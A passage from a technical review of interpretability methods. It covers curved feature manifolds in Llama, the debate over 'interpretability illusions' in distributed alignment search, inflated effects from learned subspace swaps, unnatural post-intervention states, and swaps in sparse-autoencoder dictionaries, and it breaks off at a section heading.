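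These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who edited the state at the token for the day or month. Changing the month there should change the answer whether Llama then rotates a circle or adds numbers. But these results weaken the claim that the circle is the basic unit of the computation, at least in Llama.

### Following the curve

A circle for the answer does appear in Llama's later layers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested edits that follow such a curve instead of cutting across it. The tasks involved adding to weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet or people's ages. They took states from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, reduced them to 64 principal components, averaged the states with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through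 these averages.

For each pair of answers, the experiment moved the state from one average to the other in 50 steps, once in a straight line and once along the curve. Along the curve, the probability shifted smoothly through the neighbouring answers, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single day or month.

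They also fitted a curve to the output probabilities that Llama produces without any intervention, and measured how far each path strayed from it. Lower scores mean more natural outputs:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it is unsurprising that Llama outputs those days along the way. In a more informative reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth path through the output probabilities and searched for states that would produce it. For weekdays, the states they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. The search covered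 only the first 32 principal components, so it could have missed other routes.

The same approach worked on surfaces. Given random walks over a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words, Llama learned the grid's layout. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed either the row or the column and largely preserved the other. Steering had similar effects on a cylinder, and in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. In that network, straight-line edits blurred the car, while edits along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

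For an ordinary swap, these differences between paths don't matter, because both paths end at the same state. Curvature matters more when two variables share a surface. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model picked up the distribution's mean and spread, and used both to predict the next number. They then tried to move the mean from 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. With a straight-line edit, the predictions had become much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

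Swapping a subspace wouldn't fully solve this problem. For a swap to change the mean and keep the spread, the part of the state inside the subspace must depend only on the mean, and the rest must depend only on the spread. The state would then be the sum of a mean part and a spread part, but Sarfati and colleagues found that it isn't, even though the curves for the mean and the spread looked perpendicular where they measured them. No subspace swap, orthogonal or oblique, can therefore be exact over the whole surface, though one might be accurate enough over a small range.

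### One curved feature or many straight ones

Researchers disagree about what these curves are. Engels and colleagues treat a circle of months as one two-dimensional feature. They propose that a state is a sum of many such low-dimensional features, each nearly perpendicular to the others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* instead treats each month as a separate feature with its own direction, and attributes the circular arrangement of these directions to which months occur together.

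The evidence comes from a small autoencoder that uses 1,000 numbers to encode which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. "January" appears with "December" and "February" more often than with "August", and the directions for the twelve months form a circle in their top two principal components. The overlaps between directions are useful because "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". In wider networks, the month directions become perpendicular and the circle disappears.

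In this network, the plane captures only part of the information about the months. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. No linear decoder could do this well from two dimensions, because a passage can mention any combination of months.

The same paper describes networks where the plane itself is the feature. One network learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the map couldn't have come from cities occurring together. The intact network was 98% accurate. Keeping only the two coordinates lowered accuracy to 93%, and removing them lowered it to 22%. The paper therefore suggests checking whether an arrangement matches how often features occur together. This check helps less with months in a language model, because months do occur together in text and the model could still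 use their angle in a calculation.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests looking for continuity as evidence for a single feature. For example, "midnight on Tuesday" might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday. But two separate features that are both half active would also produce a point between two days. That point would lie at 90% of the circle's radius, which would be hard to distinguish from the full radius in noisy data.

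Counting the directions in a sparse autoencoder doesn't settle the question either. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, and they regard these features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can reduce its loss by covering a single circle with many directions. In synthetic tests, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that autoencoders sometimes cover a curve with features that each respond to one part of it, and sometimes learn a compact set of directions that spans the curve's subspace. In both cases, someone still has to work out which directions belong to the same curve.

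The answer affects which subspace to swap. If the months are one circular feature, the plane is enough. If they are twelve features with linearly independent directions, the differences between them span eleven dimensions, and swapping only the plane would leave part of the old month in place. The larger subspace also picks up more interference. In the earlier example, with 400 other features changing in 4,096 dimensions, the interference is about 1.04, compared with 0.44 for the plane. Related features could make this worse, because a subspace that contains "December" would also contain part of "Christmas".

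A large enough subspace could work under either explanation on prompts that mention only one month, so a source that mentions both January and July would be a better test. If the months are separate features, swapping all eleven dimensions should carry over the difference between having both months and having the base's month, except for any overall change in strength that lies outside those dimensions. Swapping the plane alone would carry over almost nothing, because January and July cancel out at its centre.

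## When a swap succeeds without finding the variable

If a subspace holds only part of a variable, or also holds part of another one, some swaps usually give the wrong output. The failure is harder to detect when a swap gives the right output through a mechanism the network never uses on ordinary inputs. DAS chooses its subspace based only on the output, so nothing in its training penalizes such mechanisms.

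### A working direction made of two parts that do nothing

A swap along a direction can change the output only if the base and source states differ along it and later layers respond to changes along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts. The *disconnected* part varies between inputs but has no effect on the output. The *dormant* part could affect the output but has the same value on every input.

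Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 3 carries the signal, neuron 1 is disconnected and neuron 2 is dormant. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the possible swaps give these results:

| Part swapped | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
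| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal line between neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source is 4 higher than the base on neuron 1 and equal to it on neuron 2. Projecting this difference onto the diagonal gives 2 on each neuron. Neuron 2 therefore rises to 2, a value it never has on any input, and multiplying by its output weight of 2 gives the missing 4. The same happens for every base and source, so the diagonal has an IIA of 1, just like neuron 3. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 together has no effect on the output, because the other diagonal lowers neuron 2 by the same amount.

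### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence about Mary and John going to a store breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the state at the last word, indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 sits between these two groups but seems to contribute almost nothing, so a variable found there would be suspicious.

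The block expands the 768 numbers of the state into 3,072 neurons, then compresses them back to 768 and adds the result to the state. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 neuron dimensions are therefore disconnected. Makelov and colleagues trained one-dimensional DAS on these neurons, and separately on the whole state after layer 8. In each test, they swapped in the value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, aiming to make GPT-2 predict the repeated name.

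The effect of a swap was measured by how far it reduced the *logit difference*, the log odds of the right name over the repeated one. A drop of 100% would make the two names equally likely. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training data.

| Part swapped | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
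| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward layer made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one learned direction within that layer removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The disconnected and dormant parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that Makelov and colleagues prove is most effective. Swapping 100 learned dimensions instead of one increased the reduction in logit difference to only 62%.

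Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random weights that produced outputs of the same size. DAS found a direction in the random block that reduced the logit difference even more. So the direction's existence depends mainly on the block's position and hardly at all on what the block learned. They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that sit between two parts of a network that communicate, because the block's neurons will vary with the signal and some combination of them can write the same signal back into the state.

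The paper's success case is the direction in the state after layer 8. Every layer adds its output to this state, so any earlier signal at the last word must pass through it. The direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. Later components together read every direction of the state, so the "disconnected" part of this direction is only the part that three of the name-copying heads cannot read. Removing that part left most of the effect in place.

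Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they trained a direction on each pair of prompts, for instance to make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". Swapping along the direction worked, but swapping the whole feed-forward layer had almost no effect, and the same was true of swapping along the direction without its disconnected part. They also proved that each such swap corresponds to a small edit of the layer's weights that has the same effect at that word. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

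### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which comes from the group that developed DAS, objects to the word "illusion" and treats these directions as an ordinary feature of distributed representations. A network's states vary with its inputs along certain directions, which need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. Even a faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part.

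Their counterexample is neuron 3. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies partly in directions the output ignores. Removing this disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues swap along this shortened vector, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. The test that Makelov and colleagues used would therefore count neuron 3 as an illusion, even though it is the only neuron that carries the signal.

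This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as a swap of the line through that part, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result worse for neuron 3, but it restores the full effect, giving a state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5.

However, the rescaled test doesn't support the original argument in this network either. The output is a single number, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves the same line, and the misleading diagonal passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 keeps, so neither version of the test identifies the right neuron. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block writes to 768 dimensions and different directions can leave different remainders.

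Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the logit difference. A swap that moves GPT-2 from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence in a name would cut the logit difference by about half, even though the model's prediction stays the same. The learned direction in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they would treat as a failure to find anything. In their replication, a single direction reached an IIA of about 70% in the state after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward layer.

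The objection is partly fair, because anyone using IIA would have rejected this direction. But GPT-2 was far more confident than 50.5%. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. That is a large effect for one direction in a layer that does almost nothing as a whole. Makelov and colleagues argue that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a few changes of this size could flip the answer.

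The criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the network return the source's answer, which is a trivial algorithm, and that it probably wouldn't work on any other fact. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used hundreds of training pairs and new test sentences.

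### What remains in dispute

Both groups find the name signal in the state after layer 8 and almost none of it in the feed-forward block. Their disagreement may also be narrower than the exchange suggests. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote both the DAS paper and the reply, was added as an author on the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept "interpretability illusion" in its title.

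Makelov and colleagues still disagree with Wu and colleagues about whether a pathway that is active only during an intervention is part of how the network works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another reading of their results, in which the feed-forward block contains two subspaces that both carry the name signal and cancel each other out, as the two diagonals do in the three-neuron network. The swap changes only one subspace, so the two no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in GPT-2, because almost every feed-forward block between two communicating parts would need such a pair, even a block with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

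The distinction between the misleading diagonal and neuron 3 also depends on the choice of units, because rotating the three-neuron state can make the diagonal play the role of neuron 3. Makelov and colleagues reply that the parts of a transformer are not arbitrary axes, since attention heads and feed-forward blocks do different kinds of work. Removing the problem by rotation in GPT-2 would mean mixing the neurons of a feed-forward block with the state that bypasses the block.

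The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer does not localize the variable if localizing means finding the mechanism the network uses without intervention. The direction may still be useful for learning what someone could make GPT-2 do.

### Why a part can do more than the whole

In the successful case, replacing one direction in the state after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while replacing the entire state reduced it by only 123.6%, even though the entire state contains that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens.

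Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. The output here is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. A swap along a unit direction d adds (d·Δ)d to the base, so to first order it changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

The effects of swapping along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the first-order effect of swapping the whole state. So the effect of one direction can exceed that of the whole state only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

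For a single base and source, the best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. If θ is the angle between them and is less than 90 degrees, the effect of that direction, divided by the effect of the whole state, is

(1 + 1/cos θ)/2.

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. It grows because a direction halfway between them picks up much of the change along Δ and writes some of it along w. Part of the edit is therefore perpendicular to Δ, where changing the input moved nothing. Changing the rest of the state would have cancelled that part, but the swap leaves the rest at its base value.

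In the three-neuron network, θ is about 72 degrees, so swapping along the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of swapping the whole state. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, it would raise the output to about 9.3. Training that rewarded only a larger effect would lead to this direction rather than neuron 3.

At 90 degrees, swapping the whole state has no first-order effect on the output, but swapping along the halfway direction still changes it by half the product of the two vectors' lengths. If no input moves the state along w, the halfway direction combines a disconnected part and a dormant part, as Makelov and colleagues described. Their "illusion" and the milder excess in the success case can therefore come from the same geometry at different angles.

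### The training objective and the excess

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the network assigns the target answer a probability of 1. The network rarely does this even when it runs on the source input. A stronger effect therefore still lowers the loss after the swap has matched the source run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first used the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as running the source input. A one-dimensional DAS swap trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole-state swap. When they started from the same directions but trained with a squared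 error to match the source's effect, the swap's effect typically differed from the source's by only 3%.

On the training pairs, the formula used the angle to predict the largest possible effect to within about 2% to 6% for the typical task, depending on the model. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which corresponds to a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect. The excess persisted on new test prompts from the same kind of task, so it is not just overfitting to particular words.

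Earlier in the network, the whole state at one word carries only part of what determines the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped these effects in the six smallest models. Cross-entropy DAS beat swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of sentence region and layer. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review that contained the word "cherished". At layer 10, swapping the whole state at that word produced about 10% of the effect of changing the input, while swapping along the learned direction produced 86%.

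Almost all of that difference came from attention. Unlike the whole-state swap, the learned swap made the last word attend much more to "cherished". When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the attention weights at their base values, the effect of the learned direction fell to 9%. Across all the maps, fixing attention removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the effect of whole-state patching.

At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although patching the whole state, alone or together with one other region of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the input's total effect. But all of them were in the main state that runs through the layers, where Makelov and colleagues recommended looking. Their advice works better at the last word, which has no other path to the output, than at earlier words, whose influence depends on later attention.

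Inside the network, changing the objective helped only when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. Training toward that target brought the learned effect close to it. When squared error was used with the full effect of the source input as the target, the learned effect still exceeded that of whole-state patching at most locations, by about as much as with cross-entropy. This shows where the excess comes from, but a learned effect that matches its target is no longer evidence about the network. Matching the target doesn't guarantee the right direction either, since the misleading diagonal in the three-neuron network has exactly the same effect as neuron 3.

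### Published results and a proposed check

The excess changes how to read some published scores. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps and found that DAS scored higher because it had larger effects at the same places in the network, not because it had found better places.

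They also re-ran an experiment in Pythia-1.4b in which swapping a one-dimensional sentiment direction had scored 109.8%, although swapping everything at the same site scores exactly 100%. The new score was 114.7%, with an uncertainty range from 85.0% to 137.4%, so swapping the direction may not score higher than swapping everything.

The excess can also show up in IIA. At the last state, the learned direction had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases. The IIA of whole-state patching at that state equals the network's own accuracy on the source inputs. But if both interventions get every answer right, their IIAs are equal even if their effects differ in strength, so a perfect IIA doesn't rule out an inflated effect.

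Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned effect with the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. If the learned effect is larger, the difference should be attributed to the training objective, not counted as extra evidence that the site holds the variable. If whole-state patching has no effect, the learned effect is not evidence that the network uses the site. They also recommend repeating the swap with fixed attention weights to see how much of the effect depends on attention. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and requires no training.

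Comparing a subspace swap with a whole-state swap works best when the predicted answer is the source's own answer, as in their experiments. The comparison doesn't work in the earlier hierarchical equality example, where a successful subspace swap gives True but a whole-state swap would give False. The rest of the state holds the other variable, so the algorithm predicts that swapping it too will change the output back to False.

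A similar explanation could apply to ordinary tasks if the base and source also differ in something that opposes the target variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on subject-verb agreement in number. In the original pairs, the subjects differed in both noun and number. They made new pairs that differed only in number, and the excess stayed about the same.

One could also choose subspaces without looking at the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits a state into subspaces that share as little information as possible, and argues that this avoids directions of the kind Makelov and colleagues found. In the three-neuron network, the method should reject the misleading diagonal, because its value always equals that of the other diagonal. But it should also reject neuron 3, because its value always equals that of neuron 1.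 The split with no shared information puts the whole signal on a single direction that combines neurons 1 and 3, so swapping along it copies the entire state.

### States the network never produces

The misleading diagonal leaves the three-neuron network in the state (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. Such states are common after interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple proof with states that fill a disc of radius r. If the source is at (r, 0) and the base is at (0, r), swapping the first coordinate gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Only boxes aligned with the swapped coordinates avoid this problem. In any other shape, some combinations of coordinates don't occur naturally, and a swap will eventually create one.

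The same paper tested Boundless DAS, edits that add the difference between two class averages, and states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. All three produced states whose distribution differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other. This alone doesn't make their results wrong, because some of the differences are harmless.

A difference between swapped and natural activations doesn't affect the output if later layers don't use it. For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of a number, while its size correlates with another variable. A swap may then combine a size and a value of the other variable that never occur together. The output is still correct because the sign is correct, but the mismatch would matter for a claim about how the layers in between compute the output.

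In the harmful cases, the edit activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs don't use. The paper's example has two classes, A and B, and three hidden units with ReLUs. The network outputs A if the sum of the units' activations is above zero. On natural inputs, only unit 1 or unit 2 is active for class A, and all three are inactive for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state should turn it into a class A state. For one of the two class B states, the output changes to A, but only because the edit activates unit 3, which no natural input does. The edit therefore produces the predicted output without using the mechanism that normally identifies class A.

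Such an edit can also cause errors that the test doesn't detect. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third answer, C, which depends on a number from the context. Normally the network answers C only if that number exceeds 1.25. After the edit, unit 3 also contributes to C, which lowers the threshold to 0.75. If the number stays below 0.75 in every test context, the edit appears to succeed completely. To be certain of finding this kind of error, one would have to test every possible context.

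*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked whether interventions on the language model Gemma 3 kept its states within the normal range. The edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths changed by at most 10%. Natural states at the same positions differed in length by similar amounts, and 95% of the cosine similarities between them were at least 0.997. The similarity check is weak, because it can hardly register a change in one feature if natural states on different inputs are already this similar. The paper offers better evidence by comparing positions. Edits of similar size affected the output at only one of them.

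A learned swap can also pass a check on size and still open a hidden pathway, because the problem is the edit's direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an orthogonal swap never adds more to the state than the full difference between source and base.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce the problem, *Addressing divergent representations* adds a second term, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to the DAS loss. For each swap, it averages natural states in which every variable has the value it should have after the swap. The new term penalises the swapped state for its distance from this average and for pointing in a different direction.

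In the Alpaca experiment with Boundless DAS, a small weight on this term brought the swapped states closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. A second version, which applies only to the subspaces of the causal variables, was tested on a small network that sorted artificial states into ten classes. Along the two relevant dimensions, the distance between swapped and natural states fell from 0.032 with the usual loss to 0.007 with the new one. IIA was above 0.99 with both, but the subspaces trained with the new loss worked better on classes absent from the training data. Across runs, larger distances during training correlated with lower IIA on those classes.

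This is promising, but the second test was very simple, and the loss doesn't distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones. A hidden pathway can also still open when states stay closer to natural ones. The averages may cause a further problem in superposition, because each natural state has only a few features on, while an average over many of them has many features weakly on. The target of the loss can then also be a state that the network never produces.

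### What superposition adds

All of these problems can arise without superposition. The three-neuron network stores one number in three dimensions. In GPT-2's feed-forward block, the disconnected part exists because the block has many more dimensions than its output. Swapping part of the state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it whenever the change in the state and the output gradient point in different directions. A swap can also create unnatural states whenever two coordinates are correlated.

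Superposition probably makes dormant directions more common, though, because later layers can respond to many more features than a narrow test set turns on. In the earlier example with only English prompts, the feature for French text is dormant. If a learned line tilts towards that feature's direction, every swap partly switches the feature on, and later layers may respond in a way that helps produce the predicted output.

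Overlap between features can also inflate the effect of a swap, because the probe that reads a feature then points in a different direction from the feature itself. In the earlier example with "cat" and "happy" at 60 degrees, the probe for "cat" is 30 degrees away from the "cat" direction. If only "cat" changes, swapping along the best single direction has 1.08 times the effect of swapping the whole state. In the extreme construction by Garg and colleagues, a feature's direction and probe have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so the best single direction would have about 5.5 times the effect of the full swap.

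Swapping along one feature's direction leaves the state as a sum of a few features, even if interference makes that feature's strength wrong, but swapping along a direction that lies between those of several features generally produces an unnatural state, one that no small set of features could produce.

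## Swapping variables in an overcomplete dictionary

A swap is less likely to produce an unnatural state if it changes the strengths of individual features instead of replacing part of the state. Such a swap requires an *overcomplete dictionary*, a list of more than d candidate feature directions, and a method for finding the few that make up a given state. The edit depends on which features are active, so it can be exact even when more than d features vary across the data.

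### The procedure

Let â_1, …, â_m be the directions in the dictionary, and let T be the set of entries that carry the variable. The swap has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the states h_b and h_s.
2. Find a *sparse code* for each state. This is a list of m strengths, nearly all of them zero, whose weighted sum of directions is close to the state. Call the codes ẑ_b and ẑ_s.
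3. For each entry j in T, subtract the base's strength from the source's, and multiply the difference by â_j.
4. Add the results to the base state and run the rest of the network from there.

The new state is

h' = h_b + (the sum over j in T of (ẑ_s,j − ẑ_b,j) â_j).

A learned dictionary rarely reconstructs a state perfectly. Because the formula starts from h_b, it preserves the part of the base that the dictionary misses. Exchanging the strengths in the base's code and then decoding the whole code would discard that part, which alone might change the output. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) edits reconstructions in this second way, and one of its controls copies a prompt's own feature values back into the same prompt.

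Researchers have used swaps like this for some years. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) moved dictionary features between prompts when the task was to predict "Mary" or "John", and found this more effective than moving principal components. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the same task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, but edited the original state by subtracting some of the base's features and adding some of the source's.

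### A different oblique projection for each pair

Suppose the dictionary is right and we know which features are on. Let U be the set of features that are on in the base, the source or both. There are at most 2k of them. If their directions are linearly independent, we can solve for each change in strength by least squares. For feature 1, the answer is the dot product of h_s − h_b with a vector w_U, which has a dot product of 1 with a_1 and 0 with every other direction in U. The swap is therefore

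h' = h_b + a_1 w_Uᵀ(h_s − h_b).

This is an oblique projection that reads along w_U and writes along a_1, and w_U changes with the set of active features.

The dictionary swap also amplifies noise less than a fixed oblique projection, whose read vector must be orthogonal to every other feature that varies anywhere in the data. In the earlier example with 4,000 other features, that vector had a length of 6.5. If only 20 features are on in each state, w_U must be orthogonal to at most 39 others, and its length is about 1.005.

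Errors in the inferred support bring the interference back. If inference misses an active feature, w_U is generally not perpendicular to that feature's direction, so some of the change in that feature leaks into the edit. If inference misses the target in the source, the swap may do nothing.

For the swap to be exact, the following must all be true:

- the state is a linear sum of features;
- few enough features are on at once;
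- the dictionary contains the network's actual feature directions;
- inference finds which features are on, and how strongly;
- someone has identified the entries that carry the causal variable.

### Are the features linear and sparse?

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested linearity by giving a vision model an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both. The model's state for the combined image was close to the sum of its states for the other two. This held across ten such examples, but not for the raw pixels. Ten examples isn't many, and comparing whole states can hide large errors in small features.

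They also argue from theory that a network trained on classification represents the features behind its data linearly if the map from features to states is invertible. But a linear map into fewer dimensions can be invertible only on a restricted set of inputs, such as sparse ones, so the argument already depends on sparsity.

Some representations aren't linear, such as the curved surface on which Llama represents mean and spread. Linearity isn't always enough either, as the magnitude codes in small GRUs show.

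Nobody knows how many features are on in a typical language model state. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs described each state with 40 of 4,096 directions and left 15% to 18% of the states' squared length unexplained. On synthetic states of the same size, built from a dictionary of 4,096 random directions, their best version left only 0.1% unexplained. Pythia's states may have more than 40 features on, or need directions that the SAEs didn't find.

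### When the data determine the dictionary

Finding codes with a known dictionary is much easier than finding the dictionary. But *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that even with a known dictionary, checking that every set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly independent is NP-hard. Nelson and colleagues suggest checking only the combinations of directions that come from two codes observed in the data, which is practical but guarantees nothing about other combinations.

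When the dictionary is unknown, the data must also vary enough to distinguish the features. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together at the same relative strength, one "sidewalk-tree" direction would describe the data as well as two separate ones, so no algorithm could discover that the network has two features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved when the dictionary is unique. Suppose every state is an exact sum of at most K out of M directions of length 1, with strengths that are never negative, and no combination of 2K or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. Suppose also that the inputs are *rich*. This means that for every set of K features, the strengths that occur do not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Now take any other dictionary that reproduces every state exactly and meets the same requirement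 on cancellation. Then:

- it cannot describe every state with fewer than K features;
- if it has fewer than M directions, some state takes at least 2K features;
- if it has M directions and uses at most K per state, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

Each state that uses a given set of K features lies in the span of some k directions in the other dictionary, and there are only finitely many such spans. Richness means that finitely many lower-dimensional pieces can't cover these states, so a single span must contain all K original directions, which means k is at least K. If both dictionaries have the same size and sparsity, the spans match up one to one. When two sets of features share only feature i, their spans meet only in the line through a_i. The corresponding spans in the other dictionary must meet in the same line, so a_i is in both dictionaries. A matching argument from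 graph theory handles smaller dictionaries.

The theorem gives a reason to believe that a correct dictionary exists, but its conditions are far from those in practice. If 100 out of a million features are active at a time, richness would require about 10^442 combinations to occur. The theorem also doesn't rule out a different dictionary that has more than M directions and uses K or more per state, and researchers choose the size of an SAE without knowing M.

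Their second theorem is closer to practice. It covers a dictionary of m directions that is too small to hold every feature and only approximately right. If the dictionary uses the correct K and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The theorem also assumes that no feature appears only when some other feature does. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees recovery of only about √m features, up to a constant factor, though simulations recovered far more. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that two other recent proofs of recovery by SAEs also assume that features are sufficiently or even extremely sparse.

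Peng and colleagues tested the second theorem's predictions on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in an SAE of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the overlap between principal components was mostly close to zero.

These results suggest that SAEs find something real, but directions could count as a match with a cosine similarity of only 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. A swap along a direction that far off would miss the intended state by at least 0.71 times the length of the intended change. Stability across SAEs of different sizes also doesn't guarantee correctness, because they can share a mistake.

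Features that imply each other cause a further problem for swaps. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", then for any λ,

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λa_pet).

Both dictionaries use two features here, and if λ isn't negative, the same features are on in both. Peng and colleagues can therefore guarantee when each feature is on, but not its direction. Turning on "dog" at strength 1 adds a_dog with one dictionary and a_dog − λa_pet with the other, so the second also weakens "pet". Swapping both entries together gives the same result with either dictionary.

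A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features. They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if reconstruction error is low, the observed combinations of directions are close to perpendicular, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In Pythia-160M, the dictionaries from two training runs of a standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 after matching, but the runs agreed on only about 23 of the 40 features active in a typical state. Two runs of a version that allows negative feature strengths agreed on about 31.

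### Feature combinations missing from the training data

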